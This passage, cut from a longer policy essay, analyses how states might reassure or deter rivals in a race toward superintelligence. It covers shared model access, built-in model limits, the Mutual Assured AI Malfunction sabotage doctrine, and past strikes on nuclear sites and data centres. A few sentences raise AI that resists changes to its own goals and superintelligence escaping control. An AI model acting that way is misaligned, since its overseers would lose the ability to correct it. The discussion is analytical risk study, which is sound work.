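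The leader also can't prove that it is peaceful by spending money in advance. Suppose it scraps $50 billion worth of missiles. An aggressive leader would do the same to avoid a war now and dominate later. It has even more to gain from the deception than a peaceful leader has from honesty, so the laggard can't tell from the gesture which kind of leader it faces.

*Hedging for Better Bets*, which presents a more general model of rising and declining powers, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It shows that a declining state can learn more from a rising state's friendly gestures by combining cooperation with limited containment, because the rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly. With AI, containment might mean withholding some chipmaking equipment. But this can work only while containment still hurts the rising state, and a leader with a decisive advantage could ignore it.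 The approach therefore seems better suited to the years before a recursion than to the recursion itself.

Laws could make promises somewhat harder to break. Congress might insist on being consulted before any first strike, but such a law would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasts more than a week. That definition would not cover an attack by autonomous weapons that was over in an hour and involved no soldiers. Changing the rules for secret weapons programmes could also backfire, because rivals might conclude that new AI weapons were coming.

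A leading country could also leave a deposit that it would lose if it attacked. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This penalty would not depend on voters or reputation. But a deposit worth a tenth of a year's national output would be worth only a hundredth if the economy grew tenfold. A dominant country might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to attack the host and its main target at the same time, which is harder than attacking one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

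#### Shared access

A leader could instead share its technology, which Mueller lists as an inducement that might persuade a rival not to attack. If the leader handed over every new model, the laggard would be stronger in the future, so p2 would stay much closer to p1 and the laggard would have less need to trust anybody. The laggard could treat a missed delivery as a warning, and it would be only one generation behind when it decided what to do.

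A laggard that rents the leader's model over the internet can lose access overnight, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June 2026. Having the weights is safer, but Washington would also have to let the laggard buy enough chips to run them. If recursive self-improvement packed ten months of progress into one, a laggard that took a month to notice a missed delivery would already be ten months behind at the old pace. Sharing would also give a second government the chance to misuse the system or lose control of it.

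#### Limits built into the AI

If the leader's AI refused to help trample anybody, the leader's intentions would matter much less. Developers could begin by adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Patell and Guest regard this as a useful signal. As a guarantee it has serious weaknesses:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train a refusal away.
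- Rivals would have to inspect the models they know about and also satisfy themselves that there are no secret ones.
- An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent an ocean sensor for climate research, which a navy could then use to find submarines.
- The model might help to build a successor without the same limits.

The last weakness is the hardest to fix safely. A model and each of its successors could refuse to help create any AI that lacked the limits. But developers would then have built an AI that resists changes to its own goals, and they might be unable to correct a mistake in those goals.

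Limits on weapons may be easier to define. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Their owner might try to trigger them by faking an attack, while an enemy might try to hide a real one from their sensors. A missile that switches itself off over a particular country needs a simpler test, based only on its location. Either way, rivals would have to check that such weapons made up most of the arsenal and that nobody had removed the limits. Patell and Guest also consider a device that would cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. A false alarm, or evidence forged by an enemy, could disarm an innocent country.

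None of these mechanisms looks strong enough to reassure a rival that is certain the leader will become dominant and wants to trample it, as Patell and Guest largely concede. They are more useful against milder fears, and some, such as regular diplomacy and clearer rules on the use of force, could start now. Even if they worked completely, they would not reassure a laggard that expected the leader to lose control of its superintelligence.

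## Deterring a rival's project with the threat of sabotage

If promises can't reassure a laggard, it might rely on a threat instead. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is the centre of a wider strategy that also includes staying competitive and keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI from those who would misuse them.

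They argue that something like MAIM already exists. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state whether the rival kept or lost control of it, so the state has a motive to interfere, and it also has the means. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology in quieter times, so they would need little encouragement.

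Deterrence requires more than the motive and means for sabotage. The rival must also know about the threat, believe it, and expect to be left alone if it holds back.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine sabotage as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from mildest to most severe. In general terms, its rungs are:

1. covert sabotage that slows or spoils the work
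2. open cyberattacks on the project
3. physical attacks on the infrastructure that the project needs
4. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives two reasons for escalating step by step. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

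The proposal includes several measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would discuss the ladder and their red lines in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would put large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would learn enough about each other's projects to tell a dangerous one from a data centre that only runs chatbots, at first through spying and later through inspections, perhaps with AI's help. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals saw the protection as preparation for a breakout.

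The last measure is the strangest, because it requires each government to leave its most valuable technology open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to be temporary, and hope MAIM will restrain a race for some years, until states can monitor each other well enough to rely on something more stable.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a surprise attack. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM would disable a rival's project before it succeeds.

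*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the AGI race, helps to explain why the threat has to come so early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first considers a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

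(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 when π is 50 percent, and more than 910 when π is 10 percent. Well-hidden missiles therefore make a first strike pointless. In the model of the AGI race, the winner dominates completely, so the loser has nothing left to retaliate with. Fearon would dispute this assumption, since he expects nuclear deterrents to survive. But a government that accepts the assumption must act before its rival finishes.

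Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that made MAD effective and doubt that MAIM has them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | The launch of a weapon | No obvious point in a gradual process |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can see missiles coming | Developers may hide their work, and outsiders may misjudge it |
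| Known attacker | Usually obvious | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Ability to respond survives | Very likely | Unknown |
| Response works | Very likely | Uncertain, since the victim can rebuild |
| Technology stays under control | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison unhelpful. A state that sabotages a project before completion does not need forces that survive a first strike, and a developer may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. They add that MAD has worked even though its assumptions have often been strained in practice. They answer the third and fourth rows fairly well, but MAIM still needs a trigger, a way to observe the rival's work, and sabotage that succeeds.

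The threat of sabotage also has a weakness that mutual assured destruction (MAD) does not. A government that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, whereas under MAD it keeps its cities by refraining from a nuclear attack. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) conclude that even a believable threat might therefore fail to deter.

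Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, and an attempt to build it costs 5. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, trying is worth 100 × (1 − s) − 5, so the government will try unless s is above 95 percent. If the saboteur would also inflict 50 in other damage whenever it stopped the project, the threat would deter the government once s passed about 63 percent. The extra damage makes the threat much stronger, but it also makes it a threat of wider war. MIRI describes the same dilemma as a choice between denial, which makes an attempt likely to fail, and punishment, which inflicts harm even if the attempt succeeds.

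Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government that insisted on racing. The racer would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their harshest threats for an intelligence recursion. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other governments would learn how determined it was to race. These benefits are real, but they would slow a race rather than prevent one.

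### Will it happen?

Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original proposal mixed the prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects with the advice that states should maintain the threat of sabotage. A pacifist could accept the prediction and reject the advice, and a supporter of MAIM could worry that governments will be too timid to carry out the sabotage.

Oscar Delaney later reviewed the debate for IAPS and broke the prediction into three premises. The United States is the leader in this version, but Delaney notes that the roles could be reversed and that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, may have even more reason than China to attack.

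**China expects superintelligence to disempower it (70 percent).** Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or China is no longer a great power. Chinese intelligence will probably follow American progress closely, but predicting what a new technology will do is harder than spying on it, and many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence.

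**China acts (60 percent).** This premise holds only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. China would have good reason to distrust a dominant United States, but it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by copying. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

**The United States backs down (60 percent).** American voters care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to slow down too. But American leaders might think China is bluffing, or they might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

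Delaney puts the chance of MAIM at about 25 percent by multiplying the probabilities of its three premises (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Delaney treats the premises as "largely independent". That assumption is doubtful, but the calculation doesn't need it, because the second probability assumes that the first premise is true, and the third assumes that the first two are. Conditional probabilities like these can be multiplied however strongly the premises affect each other.

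Whether the premises are independent matters only if the 60 percent figures are overall estimates. Suppose there is an even chance that leaders everywhere come to take superintelligence seriously. Suppose also that the three premises have probabilities of 95, 85 and 85 percent if they do, and 45, 35 and 35 percent if they do not. The averages are still 70, 60 and 60 percent, but the chance that all three hold rises to about 37 percent. The connection could also lower that chance, because an American government that took superintelligence seriously might be less willing to give it up.

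A bigger problem is that Delaney mislabels the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so that outcome needs only the first two premises and has a probability of 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure clearly covers the best case for deterrence, in which the United States expects sabotage and never starts to race, so China has no need to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, which could make MAIM more likely than the multiplication suggests.

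### Should it happen?

To judge whether MAIM would be desirable, Delaney compares three futures: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The comparison depends on how bad the war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States.

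Suppose an American official values a safe, American-led future at 1, a safe, shared future at 0.8, a nuclear war at 0.1 and a loss of control at 0. The official thinks researchers have a 50 percent chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and an 80 percent chance with a slowdown. Racing is then worth 0.5 and a slowdown 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If MAIM would bring about the slowdown but might lead to war, it is the better choice when the risk of war is below about 26 percent. If the official thought researchers had a 90 percent chance even in a race, racing would be worth 0.9, and MAIM would be the worse choice even with no risk of war. A Chinese official would value an American-led future much less and might favour MAIM in both cases.

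People who agree about what states will do can still give opposite advice. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM should want remote data centres and computer security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what is happening and interfere without missiles. Someone who prefers an American race should want hardened data centres and a firm promise to retaliate.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

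A government that watches a rival's progress may attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is making rapid progress, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. The same analysts might miss a new model design that needs few chips. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers because its developers had relied on better algorithms rather than a vast data centre.

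Arnold also expects the work to be spread over many labs, each with several sites. Suppose Chinese analysts review a dozen American labs every month, and each review has a 1 percent chance of wrongly reporting a recursion. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 76 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴). The analysts could insist on a second source, but they would be slower and miss more real projects.

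Spying also creates a problem, because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to copy its work. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from one of MAIM's proponents, suggests that stealing a model is arguably sabotage too, since it narrows the gap between rivals, but this is unlikely to reassure the victim.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, since frightened governments would misjudge each other even without a doctrine of sabotage. They want inspections to reduce the uncertainty. MIRI considers this argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, yet without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by threatening assets that are easier to find, such as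 those unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail, and a rival would have good reason to resist it.

In 2026 visibility into rivals' AI progress improved in some ways and worsened in others. British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 directly because Moonshot AI had published its weights. But estimates of China's lag still varied widely, and outsiders can learn little about unreleased models from public ones. Even for chips, which should be easier to count, Epoch AI's high estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its low one. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and judged assessments of its capabilities imprecise and often wrong. Anthropic's decision in November to spend time protecting its weights better was a sensible defence against theft, but it could also leave Beijing with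 a poorer view of American progress.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a large-scale intelligence recursion as a red line, but companies approach it gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's production code, and nobody can say at what percentage a rival should object. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, because a developer can cross the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

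MIRI adds that a red line around a particular ability may be unworkable. A model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too, so a company could approach the line while building a product for office workers. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know even less. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools or further training.

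Hendrycks and Khoja argue that precision matters less than critics think. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", but nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. Delaney similarly argues that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

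These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they all concern acts that a government can recognise when it commits them. A pilot knows when an aircraft has entered foreign airspace, whereas a company might go from automating most of its research to automating all of it without anyone deciding to. Ambiguity would work better if governments also held regular talks about particular projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

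Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Factories and big data centres are easier to see than research methods, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from superintelligence. But this would forestall advanced AI altogether, so the world would have to wait for some of its benefits. It would also require agreement on which chips and buildings to allow, which comes close to arms control.

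### Whether there is time to act

A state planning sabotage needs time to notice a recursion, confirm the report, get political approval and act. If these steps took ten weeks, the state could interrupt a recursion that lasted a year but not one that lasted three weeks. Abecassis considers the faster case plausible enough to undermine MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They would use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line if those projections were wrong.

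Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, raises a related problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could use it to block the attack, so a country in the race might conclude that its best defence was to go faster.

The speed of the recursion also affects whether anyone would want to attack. A very slow recursion would give rivals time to copy the leader's work, and Delaney thinks it might never produce a decisive advantage. MAIM therefore works best in a middle range, where the leader moves fast enough to frighten its rivals but slowly enough for them to stop it. Projections that the recursion would take months to years suggest that this range is fairly wide, but nobody has yet observed such a process.

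### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Developers keep saved copies of a model during training, so if sabotage spoils a run, they may lose only the work done since the last good copy. They can also repair equipment and rent computing power elsewhere. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a determined state rather than prevent it from building superintelligence. Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

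Hendrycks and Khoja think such objections underestimate the drawbacks of protection. Today's best models need enormous concentrations of chips, and a developer that spread them out or buried them would spend more and fall behind its competitors. Delaney adds that a saboteur might succeed just by making the leader suspect that somebody had tampered with its model, because the leader might then not dare to use the model in its armed forces.

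Protection and deterrence conflict here. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, notes that defences must cover many targets, because an attacker can choose the weakest, and that they deter poorly when attacks are cheap. Suppose a covert operation costs $10 million and has a 2 percent chance of causing a delay worth $1 billion to the attacker. Its average payoff is $20 million, twice its cost, so the attacker should try it repeatedly. Better defences might not stop this kind of sabotage, and MAIM could become constant low-level interference that slows everyone and fails as a deterrent.

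If developers learn to train large models across many small sites, the leader will be much harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat extensive hardening as a warning sign, particularly if the leader also refused to negotiate. But a government might harden its data centres because it feared terrorists, or because it feared the sabotage that MAIM threatens. Its rivals would have to guess its motive, and they would have an incentive to attack before it finished hardening them.

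### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that a rival that interferes is defending itself. They concede that few people see AI development this way today, but they expect opinion to change and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until opinion changes, most of the world would see a government that attacked a foreign company's data centre as the aggressor.

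The victim may also have promised to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that an official American review said in 2018 that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of warning as proof that vague red lines work. But if such warnings work, they could also discourage China from the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Beijing might decide that possible American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

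Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is that a race would bring a danger of war anyway, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised ones. This is persuasive if both governments recognise the steps, but the first step is covert. They say that early sabotage can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and also that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible. A single act can hardly deliver that warning and remain anonymous. If a training run fails and its owner blames a software bug, it has received no warning. If it blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a government that did nothing. Open sabotage solves this problem but makes it harder for the victim's leaders to back down without humiliation.

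The United States could also try to deter the saboteurs. Mueller thinks that retaliating against the attacker's AI industry would often be too mild a punishment, so the threat would have to include something worse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems a "significant gap". It proposes a detailed and largely classified plan of responses, such as sanctions, and a shorter, vaguer public warning. The warning would protect American projects but weaken MAIM by making China's threats less credible. Washington would contradict itself if it told Beijing that it accepted sabotage as a stabilising force but would punish anyone who tried it.

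### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with restraint, assurance and resilience, a combination called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would use new AI capabilities with restraint. They would watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand AI-driven attacks and accidents. Resilience is the most important part, and it includes dispersing and hardening data centres, which MAIM's supporters would rather avoid.

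Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on each side's confidence that its weapons would survive a first strike, not on a standing threat to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy draws on the same lesson.

The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the others. Mazarr accepts that perceptions could change if a sudden threshold appeared. In that case, a promise not to attack would face the commitment problem, and investing to keep up could look exactly like racing. MAIM at least aims to stop a reckless developer before it builds a system that escapes everyone's control. Resilience would not stop that developer, though it would reduce the damage from many accidents.

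## Military strikes on AI projects

If neither promises nor threats stop a rival's project, a government could try to destroy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder on which physical attacks come after open cyberattacks and before wider hostilities. No government has yet bombed an AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked several times because of what those programmes might later produce.

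### The American debate about China's bomb

William Foster, the head of President Kennedy's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy remarking in 1963 that an "anonymous airplane" might take out China's nuclear facilities (Burr and Richelson, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, 2000). That June, officials at a White House meeting discussed an "accidental drop" on the facilities, according to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). The administration hoped for Soviet help, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

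A State Department study, Robert Johnson's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (1964), estimated that bombing would close China's plants for perhaps four to five years at best. American aircraft could destroy the two production sites known to Washington, but there might be others. A longer delay would require destroying China's laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably killing its scientists. Otherwise, once China had rebuilt, the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse circumstances.

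The timing of an attack was also a problem. Before China's first test, an attack would be hard to justify because China had no bomb to threaten anyone with. After the test, other countries would begin to accept China as a nuclear power. Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. The department already understood why China wanted one. An October 1963 study quoted by the National Security Archive said a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

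McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, once wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. But documents in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) show that on 15 September 1964 Bundy and the president's other senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. McCone noted the same day, in *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), that Secretary of State Dean Rusk considered a Chinese test inevitable and knew of no political action he would take if he learned its date.

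Henry Rowen of the Defense Department still disagreed. According to a memo by Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff, Rowen argued at a planning lunch two days later that a limited raid would gain two to five years and might discourage China from rebuilding. He thought the others were looking only at the next few years. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb just fifteen years earlier, and its power had grown enormously since. Johnson replied that one raid would only gain time and that two or three would be very difficult. Komer and a colleague asked whether an American attack would encourage Egypt to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities.

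China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. American intelligence had expected a later test and a plutonium bomb, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. Johnson's paper had described China's enrichment plant as incomplete, so the planners had misjudged one of the two sites they proposed to bomb.

China never used its bombs, and the two countries began to reconcile within eight years. Rowen was right, however, to warn that China might share nuclear technology. It later helped Pakistan build a bomb.

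### What later attacks achieved

| Attack | What the attackers hit | Delay | The target's later effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | The French-built Osirak reactor | Disputed, possibly none | A secret and much larger weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar | Apparently permanent | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, about 2009–2010 (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz | Estimates run from very little to two years | More centrifuges and better security |
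| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and the nuclear complex at Isfahan | Estimates run from a few months to two years | Unclear, since Iran restricted inspections |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Targets across the country | No agreed estimate | Unclear |

Israel's raid on Osirak is the most disputed case. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed any misuse.

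Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid had mixed effects. It pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route, but it also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme grew from 400 specialists to 7,000, although other Iraqi scientists have questioned his reliability. The 1991 Gulf War and years of inspections ended the programme.

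Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor slowed Saddam Hussein down if he was already going to seek a bomb, but it created the programme Israel feared if the raid itself convinced him to seek one. An attack on a company's data centre could similarly persuade a government that had left AI to private companies to start a crash programme of its own.

The strike on Syria's reactor is the clearest success. Syria had one reactor, which North Korea had helped to build. The government denied that it existed, which made rebuilding awkward, and civil war began less than four years after the strike.

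Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's nuclear programme without bombs. American officials told reporters that it had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka is much more sceptical in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), arguing that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing and that Iran learned from the attack how to protect its plants better.

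In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. Before the attacks, international inspectors had counted roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched nearly to weapons grade. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, and they could no longer check where the uranium was. Eight months after the attacks, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The nuclear programme was only one issue in that war, but Johnson had foreseen in 1964 that an attacker might have to strike again.

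In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. They found attacks and plans for attacks more likely when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept serious consequences. All three conditions apply to some extent to an American attack on China, although the two countries last fought a war in the 1950s. The dataset helps predict when governments will consider force, but not whether force will work.

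### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon divides its cloud service in the Emirates into three zones so that it can keep running if one fails. The drones knocked out two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions, and Amazon warned customers that recovery would take a long time.

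Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify data centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Nobody outside the military and Amazon knows whether the attacks affected that work. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and nothing suggests that a developer was training a frontier model at these sites.

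Iran's stated reason may not have been the real one. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* points out that the United States normally requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or at its bases. Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their American ties, or it may have hit the data centres simply because they were large, fragile and poorly defended. Some of the thousands of missiles and drones it fired at the two countries also hit airports and hotels.

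Data centres remained targets. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to an Iranian state bank. On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a long list of American technology companies, and another drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day.

These attacks are good evidence that a country without an advanced air force can disable commercial data centres in a neighbouring state, but weak evidence about attacks on a frontier project deep inside the United States or China. They matter more for countries that host other people's AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm rivals, and the host's own banks and citizens would suffer much of that harm.

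### Should the United States plan to strike China?

In a CNAS study from late August 2026, Jacob Stokes recommended that Washington run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He did not recommend an attack, but he did discuss sabotage and bombing as options for a state that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the study's suggestion that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, the study describes bombing as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

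Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, saying that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was advising them to prepare for a decision, though some headlines made it sound like a call to bomb. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking Chinese data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

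An exercise could be valuable even to people who share Hartung's view, because it might show officials how little they would know when they had to decide. But the Chinese government would probably hear about it. If it thought the United States was rehearsing an attack, it would have more reason to hide its work, which would make American intelligence worse. Public planning for strikes could also spread the beliefs that, according to Burdette and Demelash, make preventive war over AI more likely.

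### Why an AI project is harder to destroy

Bombing a data centre might stop the next training run, but researchers could keep using the latest model elsewhere, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy to any number of places. In a nuclear programme, a strike on an enrichment plant can destroy thousands of precise machines that the country needs to make more bomb fuel. Uranium that has already been enriched may survive the attack, as Iran's missing uranium shows, but nobody can duplicate it.

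The owner can also replace the chips. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis of strikes on computing power, combines forecasts of chip production with a model of software progress. It finds that strikes would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. In its scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's present computing power has little effect because so many new chips arrive each year.

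Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and doubles its stock every year. An attack destroys 90 units but leaves the supply of new chips intact. After one year the country has 110 units instead of 200. After three years it has 710 instead of 800, which puts it about two months behind schedule. It never recovers the research it missed in the meantime, but the loss of chips matters less and less.

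Attacking chip factories would gain more time, since only a handful make the most advanced chips. But such an attack works best years before superintelligence, when a government has the least evidence that it needs to attack. By the time the danger is obvious, the leading AI project will already have installed most of the chips it needs. President Johnson faced the same dilemma in 1964, when his administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China had tested a bomb.

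The victim's government could also take over the surviving chips and give them to its best developer. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* finds that this nearly cancels the effect of even a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. Suppose, hypothetically, that the attacker wants to stop a leading company with 20 percent of its country's computing power, and destroys 70 percent of the country's total. If the government gives the company nine tenths of what remains, the company has 27 percent of the original total (0.9 × 0.3), more than it started with, and the country's other users are left with 3 percent.

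These estimates depend on forecasts of fast software progress, and the analysis covers only attacks on computing power. If AI research needed far more hardware than expected, strikes would gain more time. According to the analysis, though, such an attack would be almost infeasible for China, which would have to hit more targets, much farther from home, and would damage its own chip supply if it attacked the factories in Taiwan.

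A delay can still change who leads. If a laggard seven months behind set the leader back by two years, it would end up 17 months ahead, provided its own project escaped damage. But the former leader would then have the same reason to attack.

Data centres also differ from nuclear sites in how much civilians rely on them. Few people outside a nuclear programme notice when a centrifuge hall closes, but the attacks in the Emirates interrupted banking and deliveries within hours. A frontier developer may run its research on the same sites that serve hospitals, schools and foreign customers. If so, a strike would harm many countries, and the attacker could not easily present it as a limited blow against a weapon.

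Above all, the likeliest targets have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have them when their nuclear sites were bombed, and neither did China when American officials considered bombing it in 1964. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, Soviet officials sounded out Washington about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but Moscow held back. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give nuclear deterrence much of the credit for keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A state would attack AI facilities because it thought they would decide the balance of power. Its enemy might think so too, and might therefore start a nuclear war over them, even if the attacker hoped it would not.

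### Whether an attack could be lawful

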